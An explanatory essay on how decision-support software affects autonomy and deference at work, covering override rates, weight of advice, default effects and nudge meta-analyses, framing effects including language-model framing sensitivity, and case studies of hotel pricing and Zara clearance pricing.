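# How decision-support tools affect user autonomy and deference in organisations

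## What it means to decide with a decision-support tool

A decision-support tool is software that gives information or advice to the person who formally makes a decision. Loan officers use such tools to estimate whether a borrower will default, doctors to check a diagnosis, judges to gauge whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and managers to sort job applicants. In many of these cases the organisation could let the software decide but keeps a person in charge, in the hope that the person will use the tool where it helps and overrule it where it is wrong. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied whether people manage this, but they don't always mean the same thing by words such as "reliance".

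A regional manager, for example, has a post to fill. Her company has bought software that reads every application and scores each applicant by the estimated percentage chance that they would still be in the post after a year. The software ranks the applicants by score, highest first. It pre-selects "reject" for everyone below a cutoff, so a rejection goes out unless the manager changes the setting. She can change all of it, and the software logs every change she makes. She also meets some of the applicants, so she may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the software lacks. She might learn, for instance, that one applicant left his last job after two months because the branch closed. If the person she hires turns out badly, her superiors will ask her about it, not the vendor.

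The score is a prediction, an estimate of what will happen. The pre-selected "reject" is a recommendation, a statement of what to do. It is also a default, because it takes effect if the manager changes nothing. The ordered list is a ranked recommendation. The manager overrides a recommendation when she departs from it.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 companies that used a job test to screen applicants for low-skilled service work. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The companies encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but let them hire whom they preferred, and many hired yellow and red applicants.

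### Four settings

How much a tool leaves to the person varies a good deal. The economist Alex Albright sets out a spectrum of four settings. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, is mainly about judges setting bail, but the spectrum carries over to the hiring manager without trouble:

| Setting | What the manager has in front of her | Who makes the final decision |
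| --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | The applications | The manager |
| Prediction only | The applications and a score for each | The manager |
| Prediction with recommendation | The applications, the scores and "reject" or "interview" | The manager |
| Full automation | Nothing she can change | A rule built into the software |

Much of the best-known research on algorithms and human judgement compares people deciding unaided with a statistical model deciding alone. A study may find that the model would choose better, but that doesn't show what happens when a person sees the model's output and then decides, which is the usual arrangement. Other studies look at people who have a tool and are free to ignore it, but Albright complains that these usually group predictions and recommendations together under the word "algorithm".

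The manager in the example works with a prediction and a recommendation, but for applicants below the line, she may be closer to full automation than her job description suggests. If forty people apply and she opens only the top ten files, the software's rule decides the outcome for those pre-selected for rejection, and her right to change the setting does not affect it.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

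Albright calls a recommendation a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions. Somebody has to decide which predictions call for which action, because a prediction alone doesn't determine the action.

Kentucky gives an unusually clean case. From March 2011 court officers there used a checklist that gave each arrested person between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, and the officers could tell the judge the level over the phone. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The checklist stayed as it was. About 90% of cases fell under the new recommendation, whereas judges had previously released only 32% without money bail. Albright works out that a line drawn to match the judges' existing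 practice would have stood at 4 points. The legislature in effect drew it at 14. A line at 2 would have pushed judges to be harsher than before, with exactly the same risk scores. (Judges did become more lenient after the change, and could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone.)

The mathematics behind such a line is short. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, use hiring as their running case and assign one cost to turning away a good worker and another to taking on a bad one. Suppose that a "bad" hire is one who leaves within a year, and write p for the predicted chance of that. Hiring the applicant has an expected cost of p × (cost of a bad hire). Rejecting the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of losing a good one). It makes sense to hire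 when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

p < cost of losing a good one ÷ (cost of losing a good one + cost of a bad hire)

An applicant with a 20% chance of leaving has a score of 80. If hiring someone who leaves is as bad as rejecting someone who would have stayed, the limit on the chance of leaving is 50% and the software should recommend hiring. If it is nine times as bad, the limit drops to 10% and the software should not recommend the same applicant, even though the forecast is just as accurate.

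So the manager can disagree with her software in two ways. She may think the 20% is wrong, perhaps because she knows about the closed branch. Or she may accept the 20% but disagree with how the software weighs the consequences: the post has stood empty since spring, her staff are covering double shifts, and someone who stays for nine months would be a great help. An override log that records only "changed reject to interview" doesn't show which kind of disagreement led to the change.

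### Following a tool, and the reasons for it

To know how the software affected a decision, we need to know what the manager would have done without it. McLaughlin and Spiess formalise this with "potential decisions", which are the decisions a manager would make about the same applicant if the software recommended rejection, recommended hiring, or made no recommendation. A manager who would decide the same way in all three cases ignores the tool on that applicant. One who would follow either recommendation is, in their terms, complying. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the action it recommends, which rules out patterns such as always doing the opposite of the advice.

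Even for a manager of the complying type, a recommendation to reject an applicant makes no difference to the outcome if she would have rejected the applicant anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess add two complications that matter outside the model. First, people interpret a recommendation in light of the others they get, so "hire" means little from a tool that recommends hiring everyone. Second, a manager may decide differently when an installed tool makes no recommendation than when she has no tool at all. She may draw conclusions from the lack of a recommendation, or have more time for that file because the tool dealt with the rest.

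"Complying" in this model covers every reason for going along, including good ones. For questions about autonomy the reasons are most of what matters. Suppose an applicant scores 40, the software pre-selects "reject", the manager would have interviewed the applicant if she had worked alone, and the rejection goes out. At least four stories fit:

| What the manager did | Name for it |
| --- | --- |
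| Treated the score as evidence, reread the file, and came to think the applicant unsuitable | Reliance without deference |
| Put the software's answer in place of her own judgement on the applicant | Deference |
| Still thought the applicant worth seeing, but head office had told managers to follow the software | Compliance with an order |
| Left everyone below the line to the software and never took up the case | Delegation |

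Reliance is the broad term for the extent to which a tool's output changes a person's decision, for whatever reason. All four rows involve it. The literature often uses the word more loosely. For instance, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any pattern of adhering to and overriding recommendations, whether or not the person would have decided the same way unaided. Most authors do agree that reliance is a behaviour. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

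Deference concerns how the manager reached her answer, so it can occur without changing any outcome. If she accepts without review a rejection that she would have made herself after ten minutes with the file, she has deferred, but the applicant is no worse off. When she complies, she keeps her own judgement on the case but has no choice. Albright cites reports of New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, so by their own account they had not been persuaded. Delegation goes further than either, because the manager forms no view and makes no choice about the particular applicant. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) lists "delegation", how often people let a system decide entirely on their behalf, as a separate measure from agreement and changed answers.

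People follow advice for mixed reasons, and they sought it for more than accuracy long before it came from software. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, mentions accountants who ask for advice on complex audits partly so that they can justify their decisions later, and observes that asking also shares responsibility for the result. A manager who knows that the log will show every override might follow the software both because she thinks it is probably right and because following it is easier to explain. She may not be able to say how much each reason counted.

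### The override rate and the weight of advice

Organisations and researchers mostly count decisions rather than observe the reasons for them. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the person overrides. If a manager gets ten recommendations and overrides three, her override rate is 30%.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that two people with the same override rate can differ widely in how many correct decisions they make. Suppose seven of ten recommendations are right and three are wrong, and two managers each override three of them, a rate of 30%. The first overrides the three wrong ones and makes ten correct decisions. The second overrides three of the right ones, so she keeps the three mistakes, adds three of her own and makes only four correct decisions. A manager who can't tell good recommendations from bad and picks her three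 overrides at random can expect 58% correct decisions, worse than the 70% she would get by never overriding.

For numerical judgements researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the manager first guesses that an applicant for a sales post would bring in $100,000 in the first year. The software predicts $140,000, and she settles on $130,000. She has moved $30,000 of the $40,000 towards the software's prediction, so the weight is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she kept her own figure, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the software's. The weight is undefined if the prediction equals her first guess, because the denominator is then zero, and it has no clear interpretation if her final figure lies outside the range between her first guess and the prediction.

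In Yaniv's first experiment, 30 students estimated the dates of historical events, saw another student's estimate, and could then revise their own. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave the other person's estimate less than half the weight. But very different habits can produce the same average. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a mixture of the three responses in its title. Someone with an average weight of 0.5 may have gone halfway every time, or fully adopted the advice in half of the cases and ignored it in the rest.

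The weight of advice has one advantage over the override rate because it takes into account what the person thought beforehand. A low override rate may only mean that the manager and the software tend to see applicants alike. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out more generally that agreement doesn't separate relying on a tool from reaching the same answer independently. But workplaces seldom collect a first estimate. In the example, the manager sees the score as soon as she opens the file, so her company could calculate her override rate from the log but not her weight of advice. Asking her to write down a guess first would fix that, but it would also change the task, because people may then cling to their first guess.

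Chat-based tools make both measures harder to apply. If the manager spends an hour discussing three applicants with a language model, which produces arguments for two of them and influences her questions about the third, there may be no single recommendation to override and no clear point at which to record her judgement before she receives advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how people's positions shift from turn to turn and checking whether they verify the model's output.

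Even with both numbers, a company couldn't tell whether the manager judges well, because she could override the tool as often as she should but on the wrong applicants. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits the loss from imperfect use of a tool into two parts. One comes from following the tool too often or too seldom overall. The other comes from failing to distinguish cases where the tool is more likely to be right from those where the person is.

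In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a gap between following advice and judging it. They asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from software. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the software's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. When the two assessments visibly agreed, people followed the advice more but were no better at spotting mistakes. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

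An override is just as ambiguous, because it may come from private information, bias or error, and the employer usually can't tell which. Hoffman and colleagues tried to find out by counting "exceptions", cases in which a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant although a green one had applied and was not hired. Managers with more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, which suggests that much of the overriding came from bias or error. This result is an average across managers, and the data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would appear to have ignored the test.

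Loss of autonomy is even harder to infer from these numbers. Personal autonomy means governing one's choices by one's own reasons and values. Two managers might both give the software's sales forecasts a weight of 0.75. One has compared its past forecasts with her own for years, found that the software does better, and decided how much to rely on it. The other would rather trust her own figures, but head office calls to ask why each time she departs from the forecast. Both have the formal authority to decide, but the second has less real authority, or effective control over the outcome. A record of no overrides is ambiguous in the same way, because the manager may read every file carefully and agree with the software, or she may have stopped reading the files.

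## Defaults: how the pre-selected option shapes decisions

For applicants below the cutoff, the hiring software both recommended "reject" and set it as the default, the option that takes effect if the manager changes nothing. A recommendation can only influence a manager who reads it, so with a recommendation alone, these applicants would have stayed in the queue until the manager acted. Because "reject" was also the default, they would be rejected even if the manager was away.

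A default can be something nobody recommends. A prescribing screen might open with 30 tablets in the quantity box only because a programmer had to put some number there. A default can also conflict with a recommendation. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies hotels where software recommends a new room price about once a week, but the old price stays in force until the manager acts.

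### Why people leave the default in place

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three mechanisms, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease is the effort a person saves by keeping the default, which can be a single click or much more. Chile at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

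Endorsement means that the user takes the default as a sign of what its designer thinks best. A new manager may suppose that head office had a reason for its choice of cutoff, and she may well be right. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Users can also mistake a default for a recommendation. For example, a doctor may assume that a default of 30 tablets, set by a programmer, reflects the hospital's view of a normal dose.

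Endowment means that the user treats the default as something she already has and judges the alternatives by what she would give up. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, so the starting point affects the choice. Suppose the manager has one interview slot left and two candidates for it. Ana has more experience, an advantage the manager values at 10 points. Ben is more likely to stay in the job, which she values at 12. If the slot is empty, she picks Ben. But if losses count double and the software has already put Ana in the slot, replacing her means a loss that feels like 20 points for a gain of 12, so the manager keeps Ana. If the software has put Ben there, replacing him means a loss that feels like 24 for a gain of 10, so she keeps Ben.

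### When the change is worth the trouble

Keeping the default is easier than changing it, so a user changes it only if she expects the gain to outweigh the effort. At work, the person who makes the effort often isn't the one who benefits.

Suppose the manager needs twenty minutes to reopen a rejected file, read it and enter a reason for the override, and she values this time at $20. She guesses the applicant has a one-in-ten chance of doing better than whoever would otherwise get the job. A better hire would be worth $2,000 to the company, so the expected gain is $200, ten times the cost. But if she receives only 5% of that gain through her bonus, she can expect $10 for $20 worth of her time, so she leaves "reject" in place.

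Write G for the company's expected gain, s for the manager's share of it and c for the cost of the change:

The company wants her to change the default if G > c.

She changes it if s × G > c.

With a 5% share and a $20 cost, she acts only when the company stands to gain more than $400. The company would want her to look at every file with an expected gain between $20 and $400, but she has a good reason not to. It could raise her share above 10%, which would be enough for this file, or cut the task to five minutes, so that she spends $5 worth of time for her expected $10. In practice, a manager who cares about doing the job well has a larger stake than her bonus suggests, while one who expects to justify each override faces a higher cost.

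A harder problem is that she must estimate the gain before she opens the file, which contains the information she needs to make the estimate. If she guesses too low, she may never find out, because she doesn't see how rejected applicants would have done at the company.

Time pressure should increase the influence of defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, on defaults that automatically selected the behaviour the designer wanted. Those defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and their advantage was trivial or absent when people had longer. A manager with half an hour for forty files is closer to the people who had to decide quickly.

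### How large the effect is

Researchers usually express the size of a default effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, people chose an option about 27 percentage points more often when it was pre-selected than when they had to opt in. This figure compares two opposite defaults, because the review left out studies that only compared a default with a forced choice. It therefore doesn't measure how much a pre-selected "reject" would change a manager's decisions compared with a blank form. If each default makes people more likely to choose it, that effect is smaller than 27 points.

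The effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices. To see which mechanism mattered, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design seemed to involve ease, endorsement and endowment. Studies with more endorsement or endowment had larger effects, but ease made no measurable difference. This doesn't show that effort is unimportant, because the coders were judging from descriptions of the studies, few of the studies varied the effort of opting out, and none had a requirement like Chile's notary.

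Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average d of 0.45 (0.43 in the figures that their critics reanalysed). The average for defaults was 0.62, close to the earlier review's figure, but the category was broad. A dataset on R-universe that appears to be theirs classes an experiment on the shape of drinking glasses as a "default", with a very large effect of 1.63. A tall glass may change how much people pour, but it isn't a pre-selected option of the kind that matters to the manager.

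Both averages depend on which studies reached print. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies that they publish will exaggerate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the nudge data with a method that averages over several models of this process and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. The estimates fell steeply:

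| Type of nudge | d before correction | d after correction | 95% interval after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |

The "no evidence" in the title of Maier and colleagues' paper refers to nudges as a whole. They tested defaults only as part of the structure group, which also includes changes in the range of options and in their consequences. They called the evidence for that group undecided because the data were about as probable if the average effect was zero as if it was not. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the structure average rose to 0.23, and the odds moved to roughly three to one in favour of some effect. The correction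 therefore weakens the case for labels and reminders but leaves a wide range of possible effects for defaults.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They make an exception for defaults, but they base it on the review by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't a second, independent finding. Both teams used trim-and-fill, a method that fills gaps in the spread of results by adding studies that seem to be missing. It lowered the average for nudges in general to 0.08. For defaults, where the missing studies seemed to be ones with large effects, it raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. However, I² (the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance) was 98% in the default data, and such methods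 are unreliable when studies differ that much. Nobody in this exchange applied the stricter correction to defaults alone.

Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't closed the gap. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The synthesis found that the corrected average effect of nudges was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it found no reliable way to tell which settings favour them. It also rated most of the 14 meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality, so the null result is hard to rely on too.

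Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the corrections. The two main models in the 2022 exchange assume that the true effects of different nudges are spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero would mean that about half of all nudges backfire. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, which the models explain by inferring that many negative results went unpublished. The same data would arise if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired, and the models can't distinguish between these two explanations. Under either one, some nudges can work well even if the average effect is near zero.

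For a company deciding whether to pre-select "reject", both 0.68 and 0.04 are poor forecasts of the effect. Defaults probably do change choices on average, but how much depends heavily on the setting. Much of the literature also concerns private choices such as pensions, purchases and organ donation. A manager handling her fortieth application of the day may be easier to sway because she has less time, or harder because she knows the job.

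### Hotel managers and the price that stays in force

Garcia and colleagues followed nine hotels for about 14 months, with almost six million daily observations of room prices and recommendations. Software from a separate company recommended a price for each room and arrival date, based on bookings, competitors' prices, weather and local events. The manager could keep the current price by doing nothing, accept recommendations with one click, or open another screen and type in different prices.

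Managers usually left prices unchanged. The software changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once every seven days, but managers changed the price only about once every 35. The chance that they changed it on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation hadn't moved since the last price change, and above 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. The rule about gains and costs predicts this, because the hotel loses more by keeping a price that is further from the recommended one.

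When managers did change a price, they usually copied the recommendation exactly. They did so in 84% of price changes, and in 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher rate after large moves to differences in which managers respond. A small change in the recommendation leads only managers with time to spare to look at prices, and some of them work out a price of their own. A large change also draws in busy managers, who have time to accept the recommended price with a click but not to calculate their own.

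The hotels were small and family-run, so whoever set the prices probably kept much of the gain. If so, the attention required to depart from the default was enough to preserve it, even though the person making the effort, unlike the hiring manager, would also get much of the reward.

These costs also give the software company a reason to distort its advice. The company wants the hotels to earn more, since it advertises its customers' results, and changing a recommendation costs it nothing. It therefore wants prices to change more often than the managers find worthwhile. Suppose a room is priced at $100 and the best price, based on the software's information, is $110. In Garcia and colleagues' model, the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, so keeping the price at $100 costs 10² = 100 units of profit. If the software recommends $112 and the manager believes it, she thinks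 keeping the price at $100 would cost 12² = 144 units, so she is more likely to change it.

An experienced manager learns to allow for this. If she knows that the software inflates every change by a factor of 1.2, she reads $112 as $110. The company then can't simply return to honest advice, because she would read a truthful $110 as about $108.33, estimate the loss from doing nothing at only 69 units, and leave the price alone more often. The exaggeration is limited because managers often accept the recommendation unchanged, and each one who accepts $112 sets a price $2 too high. In equilibrium, the company exaggerates up to the point where the damage from such copying cancels the benefit of more frequent changes.

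Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software exaggerates by a factor of about 1.2 for the hotels as a group. They had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred the figure from the managers' behaviour. When managers typed in their own prices, a 1% change in the recommendation was associated with a change of only 0.72% in the price. If distrust explained the whole shortfall, the factor would be 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.39. But managers are most likely to type in a price when they know something that contradicts the software, so the researchers attribute part of the shortfall to that knowledge. The estimate still assumes that managers know how much the software exaggerates. Managers who wrongly believed that it exaggerated might behave in much the same way.

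The model also suggests how much the default cost the hotels. With managers in charge, the hotels' expected loss from wrong prices, counting the managers' effort, was only 1 to 2% lower than if nobody had ever changed a price. Handing the decision to the software would have cut the loss by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel, and about 80% of that gain would have come from changing prices more often. The managers had most of the relevant information but rarely found it worth the effort to use it. The result wouldn't hold everywhere, because in the same model a well-informed manager who could change prices with little effort does better than the software alone.

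### A default the user would have chosen anyway

Suppose the hiring manager reads a file, finds the applicant unsuitable, and leaves the pre-selected "reject" option in place. The default seems only to have saved her a click, since she would have rejected the applicant anyway.

Whether that is true depends on what "anyway" means. Two managers who would both reject this applicant on a blank form might respond differently if the software pre-selected "interview". One changes it to "reject". The other leaves it, because an interview takes only half an hour and changing the setting means writing an explanation. When the software pre-selects "reject", both make the choice they would have made unaided. The first would have made it under either default, but the second makes it only because the default matches her judgement.

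People may want an option and still not get round to choosing it. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether they are told about the nudge. A manager who has long meant to interview more internal applicants might do so only after the software pre-selects "interview" for these applicants. The default then brings what she does closer to what she wanted. Whether such a default respects her autonomy or manipulates her is a philosophical question.

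To judge a default's effect across an organisation, it helps to know what share of people would pick each option if there were no default. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) call this the distribution of latent options. They developed the idea for retirement savings, where a default contribution rate draws some employees away from the rate they would otherwise have picked. In hiring, suppose managers with blank forms would reject 80 of every 100 applicants below the cutoff, but reject 92 when "reject" is pre-selected. The default changed 12 outcomes, provided that it pushed nobody the other way, but it looks much more powerful in the override log, which has only eight overrides and a 92% acceptance rate. The company could measure the effect by leaving the form blank for a random sample of applicants, but it still wouldn't know which 12 people would otherwise have had an interview.

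## Framing: how wording and display change the response to the same information

Hiring software could report either that an applicant has an 80% chance of staying for a year or that they have a 20% chance of leaving within the year. A manager can work out either figure from the other, so both give her the same information. If she would interview the applicant after reading the first but reject them after reading the second, the wording has changed her decision, which psychologists call a framing effect.

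A framing effect occurs when equivalent displays lead to different choices. Two displays are equivalent if a reader can work out each from the other without learning anything new about the case. The cost rule for hiring described earlier can't produce a framing effect, because 1 − 0.8 and 0.2 are the same number.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. Everyone chose between two programmes, described to one group in terms of lives saved and to another in terms of deaths.

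| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Share choosing the sure option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

The two sure options describe the same outcome, and so do the two gambles. Each gamble saves 200 people on average, the same number as each sure option.

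In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point set by the wording, and each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. When the options describe how many people will be saved, the starting point is everyone dying. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is less attractive than saving 200 for certain. When the options describe how many people will die, the starting point is everyone living. In that case, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is easier to accept than 400 certain deaths.

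The two versions may not be fully equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so someone who reads it as "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer it. Similarly, if a workplace software vendor normally reports the chance of leaving but switches to the chance of staying for one applicant, the manager may reasonably take the switch as a hint about that applicant.

### Displays that only look equivalent

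Suppose the software stops showing "55% chance of leaving" and instead shows a red "high risk" label for every applicant above 50%. The two displays don't give the same information. The manager can't recover the 55% from the label, because an applicant at 95% gets the same one. She also can't work out the label from the 55% unless she knows the vendor's cutoff, which reflects a judgement about how much risk is too much. If managers reject more applicants after the labels appear, they aren't necessarily making a mistake, since they may reasonably treat the cutoff as advice, as they might with a default.

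Even specialists can mistake a difference in facts for a difference in wording. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) begin *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* with a doctor who reads either that 70% of patients improve or that 30% have adverse effects. They treat these as two descriptions of the same data, but the equivalent of "70% improve" is "30% do not improve". A patient can improve and also have adverse effects, or neither. A drug that helps 70% of patients might cause adverse effects in none of them or in all of them, so a doctor who responds differently to the two statements is responding to different facts.

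An organisation can deal with a true frame by showing both versions. But a manager who sees the red label next to the percentage still doesn't know who set the threshold at 50%, or why.

### When the user's wording changes the advice

The vendor chooses the frame in a fixed display, but the user of a language model often chooses it first by how they word the prompt. A manager who is nervous about an applicant might type that there is a 40% chance he won't stay, while a colleague who likes him might type that there is a 60% chance he will.

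Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested how much framing matters. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, such as whether to put $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. Each scenario appeared with each of four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) in three wordings, making 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

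Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the models' answers in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. Most changes were into or out of "uncertain", and the loss wording usually produced the more cautious answer. In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, "uncertain" under the gain wording became "no" under the loss wording, and in another 681 "yes" became "uncertain". The models' risk ratings were also 0.29 points higher on average under the loss wording. This gap was widest when success was unlikely, at 0.54 points for a 20% chance and 0.11 for an 80% chance.

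Chance variation between answers doesn't explain much of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeating a prompt gave a different answer 7% of the time, compared with 34% when the frame changed. The models differed a lot. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, changed its answer in 63% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, in 23%. Newer models did not always do better, though. GPT-5, at 33%, did slightly worse than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

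The text of the advice changed too. Three raters, who didn't know which wording had produced each answer, scored 140 pairs of answers on five-point scales. Answers to the loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and guided the user more firmly towards a particular choice (3.55 against 3.23), but didn't sound significantly more certain. The direction of these shifts makes sense, since "no" is firmer guidance than "it depends", but the shifts are small and the raters agreed only moderately.

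So the nervous manager may get a firmer warning than her colleague would about the same applicant. She could easily take it as independent support for her doubts, even though the model was partly responding to how she expressed them. An experienced human adviser might also respond to the worry in her question, and sometimes should, because her tolerance for risk is relevant. But she can't tell from the answer whether the model was responding to her preferences or to an accident of phrasing.

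Zhang and colleagues found that stating both probabilities in the prompt, a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, cut the rate of changed answers from 34% to 7%, about the same as when a prompt was repeated. Telling the model to ignore the wording only reduced the rate to 23%. A company could require both probabilities in the form managers use to ask questions. That would make the advice more consistent but not necessarily good, since a model could be perfectly consistent by always answering "uncertain".

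The evidence that the wording of advice affects the user's decision is weaker. Cheng and colleagues gave medical exam questions to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read a language model's analysis, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.8% of cases on average, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One participant had rightly seen no problem in a patient with earwax who could hear well, but switched after reading the model's analysis, which emphasised possible undiagnosed hearing loss from the wax.

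Wrong advice explains part of this harm. Participants who started with the correct answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong, but also 5.6% of the time when it was right, which is harder to explain by bad information. The experiment can't isolate the effect of wording because it didn't give different people the same facts in different words. Cheng and colleagues held the facts fixed in a simulation, but the readers were language models, one of which was instructed to reason in a biased way. It is still unclear how much the wording of advice affects real clinicians.

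### Zara's clearance prices

Designers of workplace screens decide which facts to show and which to make prominent, and most screens don't offer simple pairs like 80% and 20%. The Spanish clothing chain Zara faced this issue when it gave its managers software for setting clearance prices.

During each end-of-season sale, a manager for each country decided every week how far to cut the price of each category of clothes. Managers had long worked from a report that showed the run-out time, the remaining stock divided by the current rate of sales. They usually cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge two categories and have one fewer price to set, since company rules didn't allow merged categories to split again.

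Selling everything can bring in less money than leaving some stock unsold. At 100 sales a week, 1,200 shirts priced at €20 would take twelve weeks to sell. With only eight weeks of the sale left, the old habit would be to cut the price. Keeping it at €20 would sell 800 shirts and bring in €16,000. If a cut to €12 raised sales to 150 a week, all 1,200 would sell, but they would bring in only €14,400.

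In 2008, Zara tested new software that forecast demand and recommended the clearance prices that would bring in the most revenue. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes the pilot, a controlled field experiment in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores, in which clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines what managers did after Zara extended the software to other countries.

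In Zara's winter 2010 sale, managers for countries where Zara owned the stores departed from the software's recommended price 39% of the time. Franchise managers, who ran stores that Zara didn't own, did so 54% of the time. Both groups priced below the recommendation more often than above it. The software's median recommendation was no price cut, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

Zara tied the managers' rewards to revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to prefer empty shelves. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attributed much of the behaviour to the old habits. Departures were about one percentage point more likely for each extra week of run-out time in both groups. For each extra price category, they were 2.6 points more likely among managers of Zara's own stores, which fits the habit of merging categories to save work. Among franchise managers, they were 1.5 points less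 likely for each extra category, though the evidence for this is weaker. Franchise managers may have left the harder problems to the software. These are correlations in company records, so they can't prove that the old habits were the cause.

The software's screen kept the old report's layout, so the run-out time was still prominent. In 2011 Zara added a revenue score to the screen, which divided the revenue so far by the full-price value of the starting stock. This made no detectable difference. In 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. A score of 43 means little by itself, but a manager who sees 43 next to last year's 47 knows that she is behind. After this second change, franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers at Zara's own stores.

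Zara changed every screen at once, so no stores kept the old display for comparison. The managers of Zara's own stores had asked for the changes and may have responded to them too, in which case 9.5 points is an underestimate. Among franchise managers, the rate rose by 15.3 points for the quarter who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 for the quarter who had followed it most. Part of that pattern may be chance, because people with an unusually low or high rate tend to move back towards the average later, but this tendency wouldn't explain the overall rise. Revenue scores also improved between 2010 and 2013, but many other things changed in those three years.

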